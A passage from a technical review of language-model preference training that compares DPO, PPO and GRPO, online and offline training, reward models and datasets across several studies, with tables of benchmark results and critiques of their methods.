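If all training prompts resembled the example, the minimum time would be about 14 times longer with the first reward model. Rescaling the scores fixes this only when the whole range is narrow. It doesn't help much if the large differences in score occur only for bad responses that the policy rarely writes. For the same reason, a reward model can work well for training one policy and badly for another. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a learned reward model sometimes produced a better policy than training with the true reward. Low variance may therefore have limited the benefit of the 70B reward model, although Ivison and colleagues' results can't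 confirm this.

### The training prompts

PPO needs no labels for its prompts, so a developer can choose prompts that target a particular skill. PPO on math prompts alone raised GSM8K accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. The math prompts account for only part of that gain, because PPO with general UltraFeedback prompts reached 53% with the smaller reward model and 58% with the larger one.

Mixing extra prompts into the general set did not help overall. With the 70B reward model, the average fell from 62.8 to 62.4. In slides on the same project, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, Lambert (2024) describes gains on some coding and reasoning tests but calls the results messy. The reward model may be a constraint, since new prompts help only if it scores good answers to them above bad ones.

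### Adding up the gains

The best-known conclusion from this work is a ranking, with data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. It rests on a sequence like this one:

| Step | Overall score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 56.8 | |
| DPO on a weak dataset, such as SHP-2 | 56.9 | +0.1 |
| DPO on the best dataset, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.1 |
| PPO on the same dataset | 62.2 | +1.2 |
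| 70B reward model in place of 13B | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Mixed prompts in place of UltraFeedback's | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Better data accounts for 4.1 of the 6.0 points between the SFT model and the best policy, but that share depends on which dataset is the starting point. Interconnects starts from HH-RLHF, which adds 1.3 points to the SFT model, so the move to UltraFeedback adds only 2.9. The same move adds 9.5 points if the starting point is Chatbot Arena's 2024 data. If the starting point is UltraFeedback with single ratings, the better labels add 0.7 points, less than the switch to PPO.

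Ivison and colleagues tried 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and trying more options usually produces a wider spread of results. In the APPS experiments by Xu and colleagues, tuning alone more than doubled PPO's score on introductory problems. If Ivison and colleagues had included a badly tuned PPO, the choice of algorithm could have looked more important than the data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares other options and finds a different hierarchy, in which variants of the loss matter by about 1 point, the training paradigm by about 10 and model scale by about 50.

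The gain credited to each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made. With equal numbers of pairs, DPO scored 57.8 on HH-RLHF and 61.0 on UltraFeedback, and PPO scored 57.9 and 62.2. Starting from DPO on HH-RLHF, improving the data first adds 3.2 points, and switching to PPO then adds 1.2. Switching to PPO first adds 0.1, and improving the data then adds 4.3. The total is 4.4 either way, and data adds much more than PPO in both orders, but the gain from PPO is 12 times as large when the data is improved first. The reward model step can't be moved as freely, because offline DPO doesn't use a reward model.

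Run-to-run variation matters most for the smaller steps. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the PPO setup that had scored 62.2, they got 61.7. With the second score, PPO adds 0.7 points and the larger reward model adds 1.1, which reverses their order in the ranking. In a smaller set of runs on Llama 3 8B, PPO added 0.8 points and the larger reward model added 0.9. The averages for those runs show PPO ahead of DPO, although the paper's text describes DPO as the better method there. If half a point is a typical difference between identical runs, reliably detecting an effect of 0.6 points would take roughly five to ten runs of each setup.

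Variation between training runs can also obscure differences between reward functions. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that learn when to abstain from acting, compared several reward objectives and found that results varied more between training runs than between objectives.

Later summaries have made the ranking look more certain than it is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) contrasts an 8% improvement from better data with 2.5% from PPO, but these are the largest gains in different categories. The data figure is for instruction following and truthfulness, and the PPO figure is for math. On the overall score, better data adds about 4 points and PPO adds 1.2. The survey also cites Ivison and colleagues for the claim that DPO can match PPO given high-quality data, but on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, PPO's lead was as large as on any other.

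### Tests on newer models

Experiments with newer models support the view that data is important, but they don't support always ranking the algorithm second. The clearest evidence on data comes from Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). *When Data is the Algorithm* compared five public datasets by running DPO with identical settings on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The gap between the best and worst dataset, averaged over 14 benchmarks, ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 points depending on the model.

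TuluDPO, a newer dataset, gave the best results on all eight models. UltraFeedback, previously the best choice, came second on five and third on three. On Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback improved the SFT model by 1.3 points and TuluDPO by 3.9. TuluDPO is more than four times as large as UltraFeedback and overlaps with it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of quality.

The team also had an independent reward model check the labels. In four of the five datasets, it agreed with the recorded preference only 70–80% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture called UltraMix from pairs with clear prompts and labels that the reward model confirmed. They added examples for tasks where the first version had given poor results. UltraMix was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best existing dataset, and every model scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with it than with TuluDPO.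 The team had adjusted the recipe after seeing results on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the gain somewhat. Still, it is at least comparable to PPO's 1.2-point lead on UltraFeedback.

A ranking of datasets may not fully transfer from one model to another, even though TuluDPO ranked first throughout that study. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how individual preference pairs affected several models and found that some pairs helped one model but harmed another. Selecting pairs for each model raised win rates by an average of 13.58 points over training on all the pairs, while using 50–64% of the data.

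*RewardBench 2* (2025) is the closest newer counterpart to Ivison and colleagues' comparison of algorithms and reward models. It started from Tülu 3 8B, a successor to Tülu 2 built on Llama 3.1, and ran PPO with 17 different reward models. On nine benchmarks, the SFT model averaged 54.1 and DPO 60.3. The best PPO model scored higher than DPO, but most runs with a decent reward model ended close to DPO's score. Even these results may overstate PPO's performance, because the paper reports the best checkpoint over a variety of settings.

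Beyond a modest level, the reward model's accuracy made little difference to PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the new benchmark produced similarly good policies. Accuracy mattered more for best-of-16 sampling, as it had with Tülu 2. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores and best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87.

PPO's results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, for example when a reward model based on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored a policy that started from Tülu 3's SFT model. Some of these mismatched reward models had top benchmark scores, but they often failed to improve the policy, and changing the KL penalty didn't help. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also lowered performance. In these experiments, choosing a bad reward model could lower performance much more than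 switching from PPO to DPO, while replacing a decent reward model with a better one gained almost nothing.

Size mattered more on reasoning tasks. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained GLM4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with two reward models and two online algorithms. The SFT model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks, mostly of math, science and code. After training, the averages were:

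| Algorithm | Samples per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added between 0.6 and 1.6 points, while PPO and GRPO never differed by more than 0.3. With four samples per prompt, the larger reward model raised PPO's gain over the SFT model from 1.6 points to 2.8. The reward model therefore mattered more than the choice between these two online algorithms, but the experiment has no DPO runs, so we can't compare its effect with that of choosing online over offline training. On AlignBench, a test of general conversation in Chinese, the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the human preferences.

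The benefit of online training also shrank as the policy grew. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B policy. Comparisons on a small policy may therefore overstate how much PPO would improve a large one, at least when the reward model stays the same size.

Adding more prompts has given disappointing results on newer models too. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts for the policy, but most of the improvement came early in training. Benchmark scores then leveled off while the training reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a method that selects prompts before PPO worked best with a small share of new prompts. Performance fell noticeably when that share rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, which the researchers attribute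 to a shortage of high-quality prompts.

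## Experiments that vary how fresh the training responses are

PPO's small lead in Ivison and colleagues' experiments could have come from its loss function or from the new responses it trained on. Researchers can isolate the effect of new responses by using the DPO loss in every run and changing only how often they update the copy of the policy that generates the responses.

### The first tests of online DPO

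In early 2024, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two extremes, offline and fully online DPO, using PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, as the policy. On Reddit summaries, human raters preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. Online DPO also won by 59% to 20% on helpfulness prompts and 60% to 4% on harmlessness prompts. On the summaries, online training helped about as much with two other direct losses, IPO and SLiC.

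These runs also differed in the source of their labels, since offline DPO used stored human labels and online DPO used labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller labelers, online DPO lost its advantage. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L labeled the responses, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Because the responses were equally fresh in all three cases, much of the original lead came from the stronger labeler.

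### One loss at several refresh rates

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta removed these differences in June 2025. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the copy. In the offline run, the copy kept the starting model's weights.

Even the offline run therefore learned from the starting model's own responses, labeled by the same judge as in the online run. The gap between the two runs reflects staleness, meaning how far the policy has moved since the copy last received its weights. The gap can't come from training on another model's responses, which can also limit improvement. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, DPO on responses from the 3-billion-parameter model aya-3B improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses worked much better,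 although the two sets of responses may also have differed in quality.

#### Math

For math, Lanchantin and colleagues used about 260,000 problems from a public collection called NuminaMath. They paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped any problem where all the answers were right or all were wrong. The table shows accuracy on three test sets, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem:

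| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, compared with 11.3 for online DPO. But semi-online DPO that refreshed the response-generating copy of the model only every 100 updates ($s = 100$) did as well as online DPO, which refreshed it after every update. Fresher responses didn't consistently help among the semi-online runs either, since $s = 100$ beat $s = 10$ on two of the three tests.

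Refreshing the responses every 100 updates is still more frequent than in most iterative DPO. At 64 problems per update, that means about 40 refreshes in one pass over the training problems, whereas iterative DPO usually refreshes once per pass. The math results therefore don't show that a few rounds would be enough.

The math runs also differ in how they treat the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it together with the copy in the semi-online and online DPO runs but kept it fixed in the offline run. Part of the gap could therefore come from a looser constraint on the policy.

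#### Chat

The chat experiment is cleaner because the reference model stayed fixed in every run. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed each pair. Two GPT-4 models then judged the results on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

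| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

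(The header of the original table swaps the two middle columns of scores. The error ranges and a later table in the same paper confirm the order given here.)

Offline DPO achieved between a quarter and a half of online DPO's gain, depending on the benchmark and judge. Only the freshness of the responses changed, so this is strong evidence that stale responses limit DPO even when the policy's own starting model wrote them. Semi-online DPO again came close to online DPO, except that GPT-4o scored the $s = 10$ model 7.4 points below the online one on Arena-Hard. GPT-4-1106 scored the same two models less than a point apart on that benchmark.

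The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its direction. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model trained with online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large. The same training lowered its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, so some of the gain in chat scores probably reflects preferences that the reward model and the judges share. Training on both math and chat prompts instead gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

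The experiment is also limited because it used only one starting model and one reward model. A full chat run of 1,500 updates used each of its 1,000 prompts about 48 times. Repeating so few prompts might hurt offline DPO more, because its responses always come from the same distribution. Lanchantin and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method, though it may not suit every method equally well. Their error estimates include variation from sampling and judging, but not variation between training runs.

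Their comparison also leaves open why fresh responses help. Later responses may be better, or a policy may need to train on them at the right time. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tests whether timing matters by shuffling the data from an online run.

### DPO and GRPO when both train online

When DPO and GRPO both learned from fresh responses, the choice of loss made little difference in math. Online DPO scored 0.6 points higher than GRPO on Math500 and 0.8 higher on NuminaMath, but 0.7 lower on AMC23. Cutting the number of responses per problem from eight to four had a larger effect on GRPO, lowering its Math500 accuracy from 58.1% to 55.7%. Raising the number to twelve brought no gain.

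The chat results are less even. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, online DPO beat GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena-Hard. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO won by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval but lost by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Both methods beat offline DPO by at least 12 points on every measure.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO improves when it uses more of the sampled responses. They created GroupDPO, which pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and averages the losses. With three correct and five incorrect answers, it trains on 15 pairs. Math performance hardly changed, and adding the GRPO loss to the GroupDPO loss made no substantial difference either. This suggests that one correct and one incorrect answer already provide most of the useful training signal, at least when rewards are only 1 or 0.

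Offline DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses, and training on fresh responses may also prevent this. Some developers counter the drop by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen responses. In these math runs, the probability didn't fall much, and adding the term brought no benefit.

### Side effects of training on fresh responses

Lanchantin and colleagues ran into four problems with online training, some of which depended on the task, so it was not simply an improvement on offline DPO.

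In math experiments with a fixed reference model, responses could collapse to a very short length, and validation rewards fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones. Unstable runs exaggerated this pattern until the answers were too short to contain the necessary reasoning. When the reference model was updated during training, runs were more stable and responses gradually grew longer. These updates may therefore have been necessary in practice, though they complicate the comparison with offline DPO.

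On chat tasks, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. To address this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, but they didn't change the training, so the policy could still learn to write longer answers.

A third problem was a fall in the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which makes responses less varied. In math, entropy fell sharply in all semi-online and online runs, with both DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO seemed to avoid this, but its entropy was measured on the frozen copy's responses, so a fall in the policy's own entropy would not have shown up. Rewarding higher entropy did not reliably solve the problem. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because the reward model gives graded scores.

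DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. In chat, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use, so the finding that this is often enough applies only to math. The most useful remedy was to raise epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each gradient by the sum of epsilon and a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. If gradients are usually around $10^{-5}$, an epsilon of $10^{-8}$ leaves the step at almost full size, even when the loss is nearly flat. The math runs used an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, which shrinks the step to about 9% of full size.

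### How much staleness GRPO can tolerate

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with fresh responses because they doubted that its formula was sound for older ones. In 2026 several teams tested this, and most found that GRPO and related methods can also learn from older responses if the loss accounts for their age.

The most extreme test is in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026). Standard GRPO typically refreshes its responses every four updates, or 1,024 times in a run of 4,096 updates. The paper's variant, μ-GRPO, refreshes them only four times in the same number of updates. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average math accuracy on four of five models and took about a third less time.

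This required two changes to GRPO. After hundreds of updates on the same responses, many tokens had passed the usual 20% clipping limit, and learning leveled off too early. With a much looser limit, the policy improved quickly at first, but training then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring responses that the policy had almost stopped producing. Even when the start of such a response has become extremely unlikely, training still adjusts every later token as though the policy might reach it. μ-GRPO therefore drops a low-scoring response once any of its tokens becomes less than about one ten-thousandth as likely as when the copy wrote it. Training was stable with 512 to 2,048 updates per refresh but did worse when all 4,096 updates used the same set of responses, which amounts to offline training.

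*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much the loss function matters when responses are less stale. The stale runs trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, using each batch of responses for 32 updates in a row. Training on fresh responses gave 52.6% accuracy. Stale runs with clipping scored between 52.1% and 53.8%, so the delay did not measurably reduce accuracy. Two versions without clipping lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a loss function designed for old data kept the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model between 46.3% and 46.6% as the delay grew from 8 to 128 updates.

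However, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested on Qwen3-8B-Base when the number of updates per refresh rose from 4 to 16. A delay that is safe for one model and loss may therefore be too long for another. The semi-online DPO results also suggest that the safe delay varies, since a delay of 100 updates did no visible harm in math but made chat training unstable.

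*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the semi-online approach for protein design. It cites the result of Lanchantin and colleagues as its reason for alternating between generating a batch of sequences and training on it for several steps. This lets slow evaluations run separately from training.

### The same number of scores for both methods

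When each score takes substantial resources to obtain, online DPO needs to outperform offline DPO with the same number of scores. Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, tested whether it does on Boltz-2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. An oracle (an external source of scores) rated how closely each prediction matched the known structure of the protein calmodulin. Scores run from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 generally indicate that the two structures have the same overall fold.

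Offline DPO used its whole scoring budget on structures from the original model, formed preference pairs once, and trained until it converged. Online DPO divided the same budget over several rounds, each time scoring structures from the latest model. The two performed about equally with a budget of 100 scores. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget tested.

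More training did not help the offline version catch up, even though an offline run at the largest budget took almost 22 hours and an online run about an hour and a half. Offline DPO also did worse than generating structures with the unchanged model and keeping the best-scoring tenth, which averaged about 0.60. Therefore, either the model could learn little more from the distribution that supplied the extra data, or it overfitted that data during the long training.

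The online version also replaced its reference model with the current policy in every round, so this experiment has the same complication as the math runs at Meta. The offline result at 1,000 scores comes from only three or five runs (the paper gives both numbers). Boltz-2 is a diffusion model, which builds a structure by gradually removing noise, and its version of DPO has to approximate the log-ratios. O3, a method that searches over the model's random inputs without changing its weights, did better than online DPO with the same budget, reaching about 0.81.

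### Learning a strict output format

Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, compared offline DPO with GRPO on a task where a response can fail completely. Their models turn a request such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker. They built a map of rewards from about 90,000 user ratings, so neither method needed a reward model. A response in the wrong format earned GRPO the lowest possible reward. The table shows the share of valid responses on test requests for two sizes of Qwen2.5:

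| KL coefficient $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5B | DPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 98% | 100% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to its fixed pairs. If the policy starts making a formatting error that appears in none of the pairs, the data doesn't penalize it. GRPO samples that error during training and gives it a low reward.

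The first row of the table doesn't support this explanation, though it is plausible. At $\beta = 0$, the DPO loss is 0.69 for every policy, so training on it can't change the model. The 0% in that row probably shows how the untrained models respond to the short prompt used for training. Some of DPO's other low scores may also mean that it never taught the format, rather than that it destroyed an ability the model already had. The experiment also has no online DPO run, so it can't separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the loss.

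Stylianou and colleagues got their best result by training the 1.5B model first with GRPO, then with DPO on its own responses plus some of the highest-rated settings from the map. The DPO stage raised its score from 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 is the best possible setting for a request, and four repeat runs averaged 0.58. But adding DPO improved the score in only four of the ten configurations they tried, and in three of the ten it lowered the share of valid responses by 20 points or more.

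## Comparisons on math across model sizes and algorithms

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO both beat offline DPO on math, but they tested only one model, which had 8 billion parameters. Model size could change the result, because a model that rarely solves a problem produces few correct answers to learn from during online training. Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026) compared several sizes in about 240 training runs, all using the same codebase.

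### Four sizes of one model

Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The preference methods used pairs of the model's own responses, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The main online method, SGRPO, is a version of GRPO with four samples per problem and no KL penalty.

The comparison also included three relatives of DPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 test problems:

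| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5B parameters, the online method beat DPO by 8.9 points. Each score is an average of three runs, and the worst online run beat the best DPO run by almost eight points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The online method beat SFT, the best offline method in the table at this size, by 3.6 points.

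At 0.5B, the online method trailed DPO by 1.5 points, or 20 test problems, which is well within sampling error. Li suggests that the 1.5B model wrote enough correct solutions to improve on, while the smaller one did not. This is plausible, but the test prompts also differed. The 1.5B models saw eight worked examples, while the 0.5B models saw none.

At 0.5B, online training took 183 minutes on two GPUs, while DPO took four minutes on one. That is 46 times as long and about 90 times as many GPU-hours. At 1.5B, online training took 84 minutes and DPO took 20, so online training used about eight times as many GPU-hours. The online run was slower on the smaller model, which is odd and suggests that the 46-fold gap is due more to this setup than to online training in general. Li's compute breakdown has no entry for generating the preference pairs, so the DPO figures may be too low.

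Training on fresh responses didn't guarantee an advantage over DPO. Two other online methods did much worse than SGRPO. GSPO, which adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens, scored 39.6% at 1.5B, below DPO, though that score comes from a checkpoint after one epoch. CISPO failed, scoring 5.2%.

### Answer format and the reported reversal

Li's main finding is that the ranking of algorithms reverses with model size. Among the offline methods, SimPO goes from worst at 1.5B to best at 7B, while SFT goes from best to worst. Li did not run online training at 3B or 7B because each run would have needed two GPUs, so the results don't show whether online training keeps its advantage in larger models.

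Much of the change also comes from answer format. The scores above use strict matching, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. Flexible matching also looks for the answer elsewhere in the response. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching, so it could solve most of the problems but rarely gave the answer in the expected form.

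| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

(The 3B scores come from an earlier set of runs, so two of them differ slightly from those in the first table.)

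At 3B, SFT and DPO scored higher than the untrained model with strict matching but about 20 points lower with flexible matching. Training taught the models some formatting and may have damaged their ability to solve problems, so these runs are a poor basis for ranking algorithms.

At 7B, SimPO ranks first under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching. The flexible score probably understates its accuracy, because flexible matching can miss a correct answer if the model writes other numbers after it. Answers that pass strict matching are correct, so SimPO solved at least 85.8% of the problems. If we take the higher of each method's two scores, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points, or 11 problems. SimPO therefore caught up with DPO at 7B, but the results don't establish that it is better.

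SimPO's weak results in smaller models may also reflect its settings. Its loss has a target margin of 0.5 between the chosen and rejected responses, measured as the difference in their average log-probability per token multiplied by $\beta = 0.1$. A difference of 0.2 per token therefore adds only 0.02 to the margin, so the loss gives nearly the same weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly as to pairs it doesn't. A larger $\beta$ might have worked better.

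The 7B models also differed in that Li trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3B and found almost no difference from full training. But the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO matched those of the first full-training runs to the hundredth of a point, which would be a surprising coincidence for two different procedures. Format errors dominate the 3B scores anyway.

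### A hidden error in the random seeds

Changing the random seed in Li's offline runs did not change the order of the training data, as it should have. The PyTorch tool that orders the data has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code never passed it the new value. Repeated runs were therefore nearly always exact copies. For example, DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

Li fixed the error and retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B. DPO's scores became 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, while SFT, IPO and KTO changed by less than a point. The order of the methods stayed the same, and the online method's lead over DPO grew from about 7 points to 8.9. At 3B, two distinct DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

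An error like this makes small differences look certain, because the repeated runs show no variation. The 1.5B comparison of online and offline training still holds, since the gap is several times larger than the variation between corrected runs. The 7B results are less certain because Li didn't repeat them after the fix. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO with strict matching comes from effectively one run of each, and DPO alone varied by four points at 3B.

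### Harder problems and the ranking of factors

Li also tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The methods had differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but on MATH their scores fell between 26.5% and 27.0%. This range of 0.54 points is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.6 points, so the MATH scores can't be used to rank the methods.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the trained task and on problems that are sensitive to format. The data support the first part better than the second. None of the models trained on MATH, so their results on it mostly show that training on grade-school problems didn't carry over to competition problems. That training also had no visible effect on three general reasoning benchmarks, where every trained model averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one. When Lanchantin and colleagues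 trained on harder problems, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500, a subset of MATH.

Li uses these results to rank the factors, attributing about 50 points to model size, 10 to the type of training, 9 to online versus offline training and 1 to the loss function. The figure for model size mostly reflects pretraining, since even without further training, scores rose from 19.6% at 0.5B to 75.8% at 7B. The figures for type of training and online versus offline training overlap, because online training is itself a type of training.

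The estimate for the loss function is too low to hold in general. It is close to the 1.2-point range among DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B before the seed fix, but that range grew to 3.2 points after the fix. Among the online methods, the loss made an 18-point difference between SGRPO and GSPO.

Li's main evidence for the low figure is a test of DPO and 19 variants at 1.5B, with five seeds each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. But ORPO, which combines the preference loss with ordinary fine-tuning, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, and even that difference wasn't significant after Li corrected for 19 comparisons. The test therefore can't rule out gains of several points. Li also writes that 12 of the 20 losses produced identical final loss values with all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy the paper reports for all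 12.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

If the choice of loss function matters little when the responses are newly sampled from the model, one reason could be that different losses change the model in similar ways. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) show that GRPO has a form much like DPO's when rewards are 1 or 0.

Suppose a share $p$ of the responses sampled for a problem are correct. GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each incorrect one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Multiplying each advantage by the share of responses that receive it gives the same size for both groups, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the adjustment for response length, the update is

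$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}\big)$$

Here $\bar g^{+}$ is the average direction that makes the correct responses more likely, and $\bar g^{-}$ is the same for the incorrect ones. The DPO update for one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\big(g^{+} - g^{-}\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin in the DPO loss. Both updates raise correct responses and lower incorrect ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) presents a similar theorem, also for binary rewards and no clipping, in which the two updates differ only in the positive weights they give to pairs.

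Those weights can still matter, because they could lead GRPO and DPO runs to concentrate on different problems and end with different policies. GRPO's weight depends on the success rate and is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and about 0.24 when one in 16 is. DPO's weight falls as the policy learns to separate a pair of responses more than the reference model does.

The formal result also concerns only the loss. Wu and colleagues describe GRPO as DPO carried out online, so their argument doesn't imply that offline DPO will match it. The 8.9-point gap at 1.5B is between online GRPO and offline DPO, so it doesn't contradict the equivalence, although Li presents it as partly doing so. A contradiction would require a large gap between GRPO and online DPO, but those two never differed by more than 0.8 points in the math runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

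Wu and colleagues tested their view by running GRPO with only two responses per problem. The model learns from such a pair only when one response is right and the other wrong, which makes it like a DPO pair. They trained three models, two based on Qwen2.5-Math and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with 16-response GRPO. Averaged over five math benchmarks, the two-response version kept 98.1% of the accuracy with an eighth of the responses and about a fifth of the training time.

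That percentage includes accuracy the models had before training. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.1% on MATH-500 before training, 74.4% after training with groups of two responses, and 76.0% with groups of 16. Training with groups of two therefore produced 85% of the gain from groups of 16. On AIME 2025, a harder competition test, it produced just over half.

The experiment shows that GRPO doesn't need large groups, but it is weak evidence that GRPO works because it resembles DPO, since it included no DPO run. The result also fits the usual explanation, in which GRPO estimates how much better a response is than expected. Wu and colleagues prove that two-response groups give the right advantage on average, though each estimate is noisy. They also kept 512 responses in every update by using more problems at once, which helps average out the noise.

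### Seventeen algorithms on chat tasks

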